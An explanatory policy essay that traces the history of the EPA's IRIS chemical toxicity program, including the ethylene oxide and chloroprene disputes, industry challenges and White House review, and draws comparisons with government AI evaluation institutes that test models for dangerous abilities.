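# What the political history of federal chemical risk assessment suggests for AI evaluation institutes

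## What federal chemical assessors and AI evaluation institutes do

The Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) was a program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1985 and dismantled in 2025 and 2026. Its scientists judged how toxic individual chemicals are and published their conclusions in a database that came to cover several hundred substances. Federal, state and some foreign regulators used its numbers when they set limits on air and water pollution or decided how thoroughly a company had to clean up a waste site.

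AI evaluation institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The British and American governments announced the first two in 2023, so nobody yet knows how well such institutes will work over decades of changing governments, alongside an industry that will dislike some of their findings. Federal chemical assessors have worked under these conditions long enough for their record to be studied.

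### The four steps of a chemical risk assessment

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. American regulators did it in several different ways in the 1970s. The version that lasted comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The Council is the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the federal government. The Red Book divides risk assessment into hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization.

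Suppose a dry cleaner on the ground floor of an apartment building uses a solvent, and some of the vapor seeps upstairs. Should the tenants worry? The figures that follow are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the first step, hazard identification, scientists assess whether the solvent can cause a disease at all. They look at studies of people who have breathed it, animal experiments, laboratory tests on cells, and whether the molecule resembles known carcinogens. Studies of people carry the most weight, but they are hard to do because the risk is often small and cancer can take decades to appear. In 1983 the National Research Council counted fewer than 30 agents with a definite link to cancer in humans, compared with about 1,500 reported to cause it in animals. Most conclusions therefore rely on animal experiments. EPA states its conclusion about cancer in one of five standard phrases,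 ranging from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

In dose-response assessment, scientists work out how fast the harm grows with the dose. They have to extrapolate from animals to people, and from the large doses given to laboratory animals to the small ones the tenants get. The result is a toxicity value. For a carcinogen in air, this is usually the unit risk, the added lifetime cancer risk from breathing air with one microgram of the chemical per cubic meter. Say the solvent's unit risk is two in a million. For harms other than cancer, EPA generally assumes that there is a dose below which the chemical does no harm, and it publishes a reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. EPA defines the reference dose as an estimate that may be uncertain by a factor of ten or so.

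Exposure assessment takes place in the apartments. Someone measures the air and finds an average of five micrograms of solvent per cubic meter. Someone else estimates that a million people nationwide live above such shops.

Risk characterization combines the results of the earlier steps. Multiplying five micrograms by a risk of two in a million per microgram gives each lifelong tenant an added cancer risk of ten in a million, or one in 100,000. A million such tenants would have ten extra cancers over their lifetimes. EPA treats the unit risk as an upper bound, so ten is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, and a good characterization includes this caveat along with the other uncertainties.

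The last step is a multiplication, which matters for what happened to IRIS later. If the scientists had set the unit risk ten times higher, the estimate would be a hundred cancers, even though the air people breathed was the same.

None of this determines what to do about the risk. That decision is called risk management, and it also weighs cost, law and feasibility. For example, risk managers would decide whether ten cancers over a lifetime justify making every dry cleaner buy new machines. *Chemical Assessments* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, gives real examples of such decisions: how much of a chemical a company may discharge into a river, how far it must clean up a hazardous waste site, and how much contamination drinking water may contain.

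IRIS staff did only the first two steps. EPA's *Basic Information about the Integrated Risk Information System* explains that the agency's program offices (which write and enforce rules on air, water, pesticides and so on) and its regional offices estimated exposure and then characterized the risk. In the dry-cleaning case, IRIS staff would have supplied the figure of two in a million without looking at the apartments. Each office or state that used the figure would have multiplied it by its own exposure estimate.

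### Why the Red Book wanted assessment and management kept distinct

Congress asked for the study behind the Red Book after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Some critics feared that officials who had already made up their minds about a chemical would interpret the evidence to fit. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a central science panel outside the regulatory agencies to take over assessing the evidence, and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed something similar.

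The National Research Council accepted the concern but advised against handing assessment to a separate organization. It instead urged agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it, so that anyone reading a decision could tell which parts rested on evidence and which on cost or politics.

Part of the reasoning was practical, because assessors separated from regulators tend to follow their own agenda and deliver late. The committee had seen this with outside assessors, and it named its own parent body, the National Research Council, as one of them. It also compared the arrangements at four federal agencies and found none clearly better than the others.

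The deeper reason is that assessments depend partly on how cautious assessors choose to be. Where data are missing, assessors must decide, for example, how to convert a dose in mice to a dose in people, or what shape to give the dose-response curve at doses too low to test. Evidence narrows these choices but doesn't settle them. The Council called such judgments "risk assessment policy" and thought that reorganizing agencies could not remove them. A new body would have to make them too, and it "would then have to become politically accountable". The Council preferred written guidelines that settle recurring choices in advance, along with independent scientific review of each major assessment before an agency announces what it plans to do.

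Later defenders of IRIS put more weight on organizational separation than the Red Book did. EPA calls the program's placement in its science office, the Office of Research and Development (ORD), "intentional" and explains that it kept toxicity findings independent of the offices that used them. In IMPO's *What Happens When the EPA Sidelines Its Independent Chemical Referee*, the official who ran ORD from 2022 to 2024 compares IRIS scientists to neutral referees. But IRIS was only partly separate. It was outside the offices that write rules but inside the agency that issues them, much as some of EPA's assessment units already were in 1983. The Red Book does not particularly favor that arrangement, but it does support writing down the science separately from the decision, wherever the scientists work.

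Boyd (2024), a law professor at UCLA, takes a harsher view. *De-Risking Environmental Law* argues that treating assessment as a technical exercise, with values left until afterwards, has done damage. Boyd describes quantitative risk assessment as primarily "a political technology" for restraining agencies. In his view, it turns disputes about whom to protect into disputes about models and uncertainty, which can go on indefinitely. His strongest example is dioxin, whose cancer reassessment had run for more than thirty years and produced estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

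Delay alone isn't enough to prove that argument, since sparse data and a small staff would also slow assessments. The former head of ORD blames the slowness of IRIS on limited staffing and long reviews by other agencies. But Boyd seems right about what people fight over. If an agency says its decision follows from a number, people who dislike the decision will attack the number. The Red Book's admission that the number depends partly on policy makes it easier to attack.

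### Why EPA wanted one position on each chemical

In the early 1980s, EPA's offices were assessing chemicals separately under several of the laws the agency enforces. EPA set up IRIS to consolidate that work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS)* (2022). In WIRED's *The EPA Plans to Vastly Change How It Studies Chemical Risks*, Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former senior official in ORD, described the problem using the example of arsenic. The water office, the air office and the office that cleans up toxic sites might each study it and come up with different numbers, which would leave the agency vulnerable. A company facing the strictest of the three numbers would ask why the other two were wrong.

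The founding purpose of IRIS was consistency. *Basic Information*, an older EPA page on the program, describes its aim as a common source of health information that would reduce inconsistency among the agency's programs. A later National Research Council review of IRIS also lists consistency as a primary goal. Neither mentions protection from political pressure as a reason for starting the program.

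The early procedure fits that modest purpose. EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System Background Paper* (1993) describes two work groups of EPA scientists, one for cancer and one for other effects. It dates their first meetings to 1986, a year later than the usual founding date. In the cancer group, an office that wanted an agency position on a chemical drafted and circulated a summary, which the group debated at a two-day meeting, normally held every other month. The office then revised the summary and circulated it again for approval. Consensus meant that no member office knew of information that conflicted with the summary, or of an analysis that made a different view more credible. If the group could not agree, the chemical went back to the office that had brought it, and after three months without progress it was removed from the list.

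IRIS thus began as an internal database that recorded what EPA's scientists had agreed on, for use by the agency's staff. EPA opened it to the public in 1988 and invited outsiders to submit data. Five years later, the agency noted that hardly anyone had done so. The database then held about 500 substances.

The indifference ended as state regulators and EPA's own programs came to rely on the entries, which made them worth fighting over. In 2025, WIRED reported that IRIS covered more than 570 chemicals. The program still had no regulatory powers. EPA had created it by administrative decision, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobbying group, often pointed out that Congress had never authorized it.

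### What AI evaluation institutes do

The AI institutes also began without a law establishing them, at least in the United States. Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes its origins in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. In 2023, he recalls, the Biden administration negotiated with the heads of leading AI companies, who agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. The British government had announced an AI Safety Institute by the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, and Vice President Kamala Harris used the summit to announce an American one to run the tests.

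Both institutes have since changed names. The UK institute is now the AI Security Institute. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

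A company signs an agreement on how the institute's staff get access to a model and when they may share information about the tests. The staff then test whether the model can do certain dangerous things. In Reich's time the list covered help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Much of the work was developing the tests. Companies already practiced red teaming, or attacking their own models to find failures, but each had its own version, and Reich called the standards "preposterously immature". The institute wanted tests that others could repeat with the same result.

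The center can test some models without a company's cooperation. Its page at NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download after its release in June 2026. The center also writes guidance, and in late 2026 NIST was seeking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

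This work produces information. The US institute wrote no rules, and Reich says its staff were "always at pains" to deny that they certified models as safe. They had to insist because companies stood to gain from the confusion. A firm whose model had been through government tests could say that it hadn't relied only on its own tests, and could hope for some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. Reich, who thinks well of the arrangement, says this is why it was easy to negotiate. It also means that cooperation may last only as long as companies find the tests useful. The center's 2025 instructions bring it even closer to the firms it tests. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reported that the center was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

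### Why compare them, and what counts as lasting

Federal chemical assessors and AI evaluation institutes can be compared because both are small government science bodies that judge the products of a powerful industry. IRIS had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff in 2007, according to GAO. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join the US institute, which he says ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the center as tiny that November, and without a permanent leader. Neither IRIS nor the US institute could order a company to do anything, but both could publish findings that led someone else to do so.

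The thing to look for in the record is durability, which has four parts: whether a body survives, whether it keeps producing, whether it stays free to report what it finds, and whether anyone uses its findings. These need separate scores because a body can do well on some and badly on others. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, IRIS was in no danger of closing, its budget was growing, and users consulted its database about nine million times a year. Yet GAO found that EPA had completed only four assessments in the two years combined, while many of the old entries were going out of date.

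The main dates, for chemicals and AI together, are these.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The National Research Council publishes the Red Book |
| 1985 | EPA creates IRIS |
| 1988 | EPA opens the IRIS database to the public |
| 2004 | The White House budget office begins managing interagency review of IRIS drafts |
| 2009 | GAO adds IRIS to its list of high-risk government programs |
| 2011 | The National Research Council reports on EPA's formaldehyde assessment |
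| 2018 | A Senate spending bill suggests folding IRIS into another EPA program |
| 2023 | The UK and US governments announce AI safety institutes |
| 2025 | EPA announces the breakup of ORD; the US center becomes CAISI |
| 2026 | IRIS comes to an end; the US center becomes CAISSI |

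## How an IRIS value entered regulation and how companies contested it

Ethylene oxide is a gas that causes cancer. Chemical makers turn it into antifreeze, plastics and adhesives, and sterilization companies use it on medical equipment that heat or steam would ruin. In 2016 IRIS published a new toxicity value for it, about 60 times higher than the one EPA had relied on in 2006. Companies that make and use the gas spent most of the following decade trying to overturn the new value.

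### From sterilizer workers to a unit risk

The assessment took EPA eighteen years, from 1998 to 2016, with two rounds of public comment and review by the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. EPA's *Evaluation of the Inhalation Carcinogenicity of Ethylene Oxide* (2016) bases its value on a single large study. Federal researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health followed more than 18,000 workers who had used the gas to sterilize medical supplies and spices. They estimated how much each worker had breathed and looked at who got cancer. Deaths from lymphoid cancers, such as non-Hodgkin lymphoma and myeloma, became more common as exposure rose, mainly among men. Breast cancer among women also became more common with exposure.

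The study had two weaknesses that came up repeatedly later. The workforce was large, but it had only 53 deaths from lymphoid cancer and somewhat more than 200 cases of breast cancer. Hardly anyone had measured the gas in these plants before 1978, so the researchers had to estimate earlier exposures with a statistical model, using records such as the size of each sterilizer.

EPA wanted to estimate the cancer risk to people who live near a plant and breathe far less ethylene oxide than the workers did. It needed a curve fitted to the worker data that it could extend to lower exposures. It tried several shapes and chose two connected straight lines, steep at low exposures and flatter at high ones. It based this choice partly on statistical measures of fit and partly on plotting the candidates against averages of the data to see which did best at low exposures. Only the steep line matters for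 people near the plant. EPA used it to find the exposure that would raise a person's lifetime risk by about one percentage point, took a cautious low estimate of that exposure, and drew a straight line from there to zero. It justified this last line with evidence that ethylene oxide causes cancer by damaging DNA.

For deaths from lymphoid cancer, this procedure gives a unit risk of 0.0011 per microgram per cubic meter. Including nonfatal cases raises the figure to 0.0029, and adding breast cancer raises it to 0.0033. EPA then adjusted for children being more susceptible than adults, which it assumes by default for chemicals that cause mutations when there are no data on children, and arrived at a final value of 0.005.

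Each of these steps is easy to defend, yet together they more than quadrupled the number. The allowance for children came from an agency guideline, without any evidence specific to ethylene oxide, and is a good example of what the Red Book called risk assessment policy. The decision to use human instead of animal data mattered far more. Estimates from mice and rats were about a hundred times lower. EPA set them aside because, when human data are good enough, the assessor doesn't have to guess how a rodent's risk translates into a person's.

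Like other unit risks, the value was an upper bound, and EPA described its confidence in it as relatively high. EPA thought the true figure for breast cancer could plausibly be as low as a quarter of its estimate. For lymphoid cancer, its alternative calculations ranged from half to about three times the figure it chose.

### What the number does in a calculation

Suppose the air outside a house contains an average of 0.02 micrograms of ethylene oxide per cubic meter, or about 11 parts per trillion. Multiplying that concentration by the unit risk of 0.005 gives an added lifetime cancer risk of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. When EPA regulates hazardous air pollutants, it generally treats any higher risk as unacceptable, which makes 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter the highest acceptable concentration of ethylene oxide.

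In March 2026 EPA suggested that the value could have been up to five times lower. With a unit risk of 0.001, the same air would carry a risk of 1 in 50,000, and the limit would rise to 0.1 micrograms. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, sampled the air for five days at three residential locations in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The table converts its averages into micrograms and applies both values.

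| Air | Micrograms per cubic meter | Added cancers per 10,000 people, IRIS value | Added cancers per 10,000 people, one-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's usual limit | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Groves | 0.092 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Port Neches, second site | 0.137 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Port Neches, first site | 0.315 | 15.7 | 3.1 |

With the IRIS value, all three places are well over the limit. With the lower one, Groves passes and Port Neches still fails. (The calculation assumes that people breathe this air for a lifetime, which five days of sampling cannot establish.)

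EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rule for sterilization plants, takes the factor of five from a memo that the agency's own scientists wrote in 2019. They calculated that a different curve, which also fitted the data well, could have lowered the value by up to a factor of two. Using the central estimate instead of the upper bound could have lowered it by up to a factor of three, and making both changes by up to a factor of five. Using the central estimate, the larger change, is a decision to be less cautious and doesn't reflect new information about ethylene oxide.

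EPA asked for comments on whether the existing value was still fit to use, but did not propose a replacement. In April, the agency's deputy administrator repeated the factor of five in a memo to EPA's offices and left out the words "could have" (Fotouhi, 2026).

### Where the value went

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA regulates hazardous air pollutants in two stages. It first sets standards based on what the better-controlled plants in an industry already achieve. Within eight years it must check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and tighten the standards if it isn't. This check uses a multiplication like the one above, so a new toxicity value directly changes the result.

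EPA did the check for commercial sterilizers in 2006. It used a California cancer estimate that built on EPA's own 1985 assessment, and it concluded that the existing standards were good enough. Under the 2016 value, that conclusion no longer held. A plant that posed a risk of 1 in 100,000 by the old figure posed a risk of 6 in 10,000 by the new one, with the same emissions. *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers* (Vargas 2026) describes the rule that EPA issued in 2024 as a result, which was meant to cut the industry's emissions by 90 percent. Plants had to enclose the areas where gas leaked into room air, all but the smallest had to measure their emissions continuously, and the larger ones faced stricter limits.

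EPA also applied the value to chemical manufacturers. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, it used the value in a rule for plants that make a range of organic chemicals, after calculating that the most exposed neighbors faced four times the risk it considers acceptable. It issued another rule for chemical plants in May 2024 and proposed one that December for makers of polyether polyols, which are used in plastics. ALL4's *U.S. EPA’s Proposed Amendments to the Ethylene Oxide Sterilizer Rule*, which the environmental consultancy wrote for its industrial clients, identifies the revised value as EPA's stated reason for reassessing the risk.

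Other IRIS values were used more widely. *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the uses. Risk assessors at Superfund sites, the country's worst hazardous waste sites, used IRIS values unless they had a reason not to. EPA also used them for the screening levels that its regional offices apply to contaminated soil and water, for its drinking water goals, and for cleanups at facilities that handle hazardous waste. State agencies routinely wrote them into cleanup standards and air programs. ProPublica adds that some foreign governments relied on IRIS because they could not pay for their own toxicologists.

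States could set their own values, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality derives toxicity factors for its reviews of air permits. In 2020 it finished an assessment of ethylene oxide that put the cancer risk about 3,000 times lower than EPA's. By that estimate, breathing the worst air in the table for a lifetime would carry a risk of roughly one in two million. California has also been working on a new value. OEHHA's *EtO Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk* (2026), a draft from the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, compares how EPA and Texas got such different results.

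The value also ended up in civil courts. In August 2018 EPA published a national screening of toxic air pollution that used the value, and reported that several areas could have elevated cancer risks from long-term exposure to ethylene oxide. Residents of those areas were alarmed, and some sued. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds EPA's Assessment of Cancer Risk from Ethylene Oxide* (2024) mentions suits in Illinois, California, Georgia and New Mexico by people living near sterilization plants.

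### Why the value was costly and hard to challenge

Companies' costs came from the rules that used IRIS assessments, since IRIS itself could not order a company to do anything. Once an agency sets the maximum acceptable risk at 1 in 10,000, a chemical's potency determines how much of it may be in the air. A 60-fold increase in potency lowers the acceptable concentration 60-fold, and somebody has to pay for the equipment needed to meet the lower limit. A company might also face the same potency value in an air permit, then at a waste site, then in a neighbor's lawsuit.

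An IRIS value was harder to challenge in court than a regulation. Companies can ask a court to strike down an agency's final actions, but in a case brought by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1994 that IRIS values are not final actions. A company had to wait until EPA used the value in a rule and then sue over the rule, which was little help if a state regulator or a jury used the value against it.

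Industry groups complained that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide had the practical force of a regulation but had never gone through rulemaking. The complaint had merit but is easy to overstate, because EPA had taken public comment on ethylene oxide twice before it published the value and had to answer objections again in each rule that used it.

### Requests for correction

Companies could challenge a value directly, for example under the Information Quality Act, a section of a spending law that Congress passed in 2000. Under EPA's guidelines for implementing the act, anyone affected by information the agency has published can request a correction and, if EPA refuses, appeal to a panel of senior officials.

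In September 2018, the American Chemistry Council filed a *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2018) on ethylene oxide. The request was formally about the national air screening that EPA had published a month earlier, but its real target was the IRIS value that the screening used. *ORD review of comments on the IRIS Ethylene Oxide assessment* (Cascio, 2021) went through the Council's scientific objections on behalf of the science office that housed IRIS. EPA then denied the request in December 2021, more than three years after the Council filed it (EPA, 2021). The Council appealed in March 2022 (American Chemistry Council, 2022), and EPA turned the appeal down in July (EPA, 2022).

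The other long campaign concerned chloroprene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber neoprene. Denka Performance Elastomer owns a plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, which it bought from DuPont in 2015 and describes as the only neoprene factory in the United States. IRIS had assessed chloroprene in 2010. Denka filed its first request in June 2017. EPA reviewed the newer studies, concluded that they would not change the result, and denied the request in January 2018. In its appeal, Denka Performance Elastomer (2018) argued that the unit risk was about 156 times too high, that EPA had mostly ignored its evidence, and that the plant might have to close if EPA kept the value.

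Denka Performance Elastomer tried again with new modeling in its *Request for Correction* (2021). EPA (2022) refused in March, saying that new studies do not by themselves make an existing value outdated. EPA's acting science chief wrote that the process was meant to fix errors and that Denka had not identified any. Denka appealed again, a panel of three officials considered the case in October, and EPA (2022) still left the value unchanged. Denka sued in January 2023. Inside TSCA's *EPA Faces Rare IQA Suit Over Refusal To Loosen Chloroprene IRIS Value* (2023) noted that the suit might be hard to win because courts had long held that nobody can enforce the Information Quality Act.

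None of these requests got EPA to change a number, but they may still have helped the companies that filed them. The Intercept (2022) argued that Denka's request and its earlier lobbying had given the company more time. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much, because EPA's rules take years anyway. Meanwhile, Denka says it spent over $35 million and cut its chloroprene emissions by 85 percent from their 2014 level, according to European Rubber Journal's *Denka sues EPA over chloroprene toxicity assessment*.

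The refusals also exposed a gap in how IRIS worked. A company that had newer evidence but no error to point to needed a fresh assessment, which required an EPA office to nominate the chemical and IRIS to have the staff to take it on. One of EPA's regional offices had nominated chloroprene, but it withdrew the nomination in July 2021 with an email praising the 2010 assessment. A congressional committee later alleged that officials in the science office had written the email themselves, according to European Rubber Journal's *US congress probes EPA actions against Denka chloroprene rubber plant*. If that is true, the people responsible for the value helped decide not to reopen it. This would not make the value wrong, but it gave the company's allies in Congress a stronger complaint than their objections to the toxicology.

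### The suit over ethylene oxide

The 2020 rule for chemical plants gave companies a chance to challenge the ethylene oxide value in court. Huntsman Petrochemical and the American Chemistry Council sued that year, and the Louisiana Chemical Association joined them later. EPA agreed to reconsider because Texas had completed its rival assessment a few months after the comment period on the rule closed. After another round of comments, EPA (2022) decided in December to keep the IRIS value, and the case went ahead.

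Judge Garcia's opinion in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) reviews the science in some detail. The companies first challenged the researchers' reconstruction of workers' exposures before 1978. If early workers had breathed much more gas than the researchers estimated, the gas would be less potent than it seemed. The Science Advisory Board had called some of the estimates "surprising". EPA replied that it had explained those estimates to the Board, which still considered the study the best one to use.

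The companies next accused EPA of "simply eyeballing" the data to get the steep curve it wanted. EPA answered that it had looked at the plots only alongside the statistical measures, and had done so because a curve can fit the data well overall but poorly at the low exposures that matter to people living nearby. It also pointed out that the risk from chemicals that cause cancer in workers commonly rises steeply with exposure and then levels off.

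Texas had used one shallow straight line and supported it with what it called a reality check. It ran EPA's model on the workers in the original study and found that the model predicted more deaths from lymphoid cancer than had occurred. EPA responded that workers tend to be healthier than the general population, so a study of workers will find fewer deaths than national statistics predict. Texas had allowed for this with a reduction of 15 or 16 percent, but the study's data indicated 22 to 28 percent. The companies' briefs did not address the difference. Texas had also adjusted a graph to make its line look consistent with the data, and EPA found that the adjusted graph implied that people with no added exposure had twice their normal risk.

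The court ruled for EPA on every point without deciding that the value was right. Judges give an agency's scientific work an "extreme degree of deference", and Garcia asked only whether EPA had considered the objections and given rational answers. He wrote that the companies' approach to the statistics "may have advantages".

Texas has since asked the National Academies to examine the assessment behind its rival value, and the National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025) reports a lack of confidence in that assessment. The committee criticized the state for leaving out key studies of exposed people, for the limits of its modeling, and for relying on unpublished data to validate the result. The review removes the main alternative to EPA's value but does not prove that EPA's value is correct.

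The suit gained the companies very little at the time. But because the court had deferred to EPA, its ruling protected the value only while EPA supported it. In the March 2026 proposal, EPA acknowledged that it had won the case but cited the choice of curve as a reason to stop using the value. It also listed two studies from 2025 as new evidence. It did not claim that either study indicated a lower risk, only that new information could plausibly change its understanding. Four years earlier, it had told Denka that new studies were not enough. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected in its comments that EPA was ignoring evidence that the agency and the court had already addressed.

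### Ethylene oxide made in the body

Industry's simplest argument is that the human body makes ethylene oxide in its normal metabolism, so if it already contains far more of the gas than a neighbor could inhale from a plant, the extra amount can hardly matter. *EPA Should Revise Its Assessment of Medical Supply Sterilant*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it implausible that air with more than 0.1 parts per trillion of the gas could raise anyone's risk of cancer. Fotouhi's memo makes a similar comparison, citing criticism that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the body as an example of what happens when assessors stack one cautious assumption on another.

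The comparison is striking partly because of the benchmark chosen. At 0.1 parts per trillion, the unit risk gives an added risk of one in a million. EPA's usual limit for acceptable air is an added risk of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, about a hundred times more. If the memo's comparison starts from the lower concentration, as the think tank's does, then the gap between the body's own ethylene oxide and the air EPA would object to is closer to a factor of 100, which is still large.

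EPA's scientists replied that the unit risk measures the risk added to what people already face from other sources. Ethylene oxide made by the body could also cause cancer, but any such cases would already be part of the normal cancer rate. They noted that the workers in the sterilizer study made ethylene oxide in their bodies like everyone else, and those who had inhaled more of it at work still got more cancer. In the Huntsman case, EPA called the companies' study "highly speculative" and argued that nobody could measure background levels reliably enough to include them in the assessment.

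EPA conceded that if natural levels in the body turned out to be high and scientists could measure them reliably, the effect of a small additional dose would be harder to detect. This seems to be the sound part of the industry's case. In a town with a few parts per trillion of ethylene oxide in its air, nobody could distinguish the extra cancers from those that occur anyway. The value at those concentrations depends on extrapolating from workers who breathed much more. The comparison with natural levels is a reason to treat the result as uncertain, but it doesn't establish that the risk is zero or which number to use instead.

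### Lobbying and the No IRIS Act

While the petitions and the suit were failing, opponents moved from disputing individual values to asking the government to stop using IRIS altogether. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new conservative administration, proposed eliminating the program, citing "questionable science" and "billions in economic costs", as ProPublica reported. On January 27, 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, more than 80 industry groups sent EPA a joint letter urging it not to base rules on IRIS assessments.

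Companies soon got the relief on ethylene oxide that they had failed to win through years of scientific argument. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the sterilizer rule, and the administration invited companies to apply for exemptions. *EPA Announced it Will Reconsider Emissions Standards for Carcinogen (Ethylene Oxide)* (Harvard EELP, 2026) reports that the American Chemistry Council requested a two-year exemption for all its members, which could have covered 88 plants that emit the gas. In July the president exempted 41 facilities from the sterilizer rule for two years; EPA counts 89 commercial sterilizers in the country. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) describes similar exemptions for scores of facilities under the 2024 rule for chemical plants, which EPA was also rewriting.

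The administration had come in promising to deregulate and might well have done all this without the letter. The change since the Huntsman case was in who ran the agency. Before joining the government, Fotouhi had worked as a lawyer for Medline, a medical supply company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA told ProPublica that he had met all his ethics obligations.

The March 2026 proposal goes further than the exemptions because it would remove EPA's risk-based standards. EPA estimates that the whole package would let sterilizers emit 7.8 more tons of ethylene oxide a year than under the 2024 rule, but did not estimate the effect on health. EPA's first argument for the proposal is that Congress allowed it only one risk review for each industry, and that it had already done the one for sterilizers in 2006. Its doubts about the IRIS value are its second argument.

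This legal argument could matter more for toxicity assessment than any dispute over curves. If the courts accept it, EPA could not set new risk-based air standards for an industry it has already reviewed, even if, as Vargas points out, new toxicity data appear. Even a finding that a chemical is 60 times as potent as scientists had thought could not directly change those standards. EPA replies that it must still review pollution control technology every eight years and can accept higher costs in those reviews when a pollutant is especially dangerous. The agency has already acted on the new approach once. According to ALL4, it finished the polyether polyols rule in March 2026 without the requirements that came from a second risk review.

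Republicans in Congress introduced the No IRIS Act in 2025 with the chemical industry's support. The bill would forbid EPA to use IRIS assessments in rules, enforcement actions or permits, but it would not stop scientists from producing them. Neither the House nor the Senate had voted on it by the spring of 2026.

By then its supporters needed it less. In the April memo, Fotouhi ended the program's central role, told EPA's offices to review their past uses of IRIS values, and advised states and other outside users to consider doing the same. He also ordered a disclaimer on the IRIS website that the values are not necessarily intended as regulatory levels. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wants to ignore a permit or a regulation could now point to the memo. EPA denied this and said that any change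 to a permit or standard would still have to go through a public process. Targ and colleagues told their clients that some companies may choose to challenge existing standards on the grounds the memo lists. One of those colleagues, Matthew Leopold, had been on the Chamber of Commerce's brief against EPA in the Huntsman case.

The memo is weaker than the bill in one respect, because a later administrator could withdraw it with another memo, while a ban written into law would last until Congress repealed it.

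## How White House and interagency review slowed IRIS

Some federal agencies were among the largest polluters with a stake in IRIS. The military, the Energy Department and NASA used many of the same chemicals as private companies, so a stricter toxicity value could raise their cleanup costs too. From 2004 they could object to EPA's drafts in private reviews, without the petitions or lawsuits that companies needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees budgets and regulations, managed these reviews.

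### What the reviewers stood to pay

The most expensive chemical was trichloroethylene (TCE), a metal-degreasing solvent that people had widely dumped into the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *How Environmentalists Lost the Battle Over TCE* cites a 2003 internal Air Force report that counted 1,400 contaminated Pentagon sites. The Air Force was already spending $5 billion a year to clean up TCE at its bases. It expected EPA to make the drinking water limit at least five times stricter, which it thought would cost another $1.5 billion.

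Other chemicals raised similar problems. Naphthalene makes up 1 to 3 percent of military jet fuel and contaminates many bases. Perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, had been found in drinking water around the country. An Air Force colonel told a National Academies panel that "every additional layer of science-policy precaution" in the perchlorate assessment would make it harder to test weapons. He was objecting to the assessment's practical consequences, which the Red Book would have left to risk managers to weigh.

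Health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the institute behind the ethylene oxide study, could also review the drafts. But the Defense Department had pressed hardest for a larger role. In 2005 it complained to EPA that it had no say in which chemicals IRIS would update, according to *Integrity of Public Toxics Database threatened by Interagency Review* (2008), a case study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

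### Two reviews with no deadline

OMB started reviewing draft IRIS assessments after other agencies had fought EPA over perchlorate, naphthalene and TCE. At first it reviewed only selected drafts, but in 2005 it began to require two reviews of every one.

The first review came after EPA's own offices had commented on a draft. OMB chose which agencies would see the draft and passed their comments to EPA along with its own. EPA revised the draft and explained in writing how it had dealt with each point. EPA could send the draft to outside scientists for peer review only after OMB said it was satisfied. After peer review, EPA revised the draft again and sent it back to OMB and the agencies for the second review. EPA could not publish until OMB agreed.

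OMB gave most of these instructions orally. It set no deadline for its reviews of IRIS assessments, although it generally has 90 days to review a regulation. GAO also asked what authority OMB was using. The executive orders on White House review covered regulations and "significant guidance", and OMB had not classified IRIS assessments as either. OMB officials cited a general authority that they said predated January 2007, when the president extended the orders to guidance.

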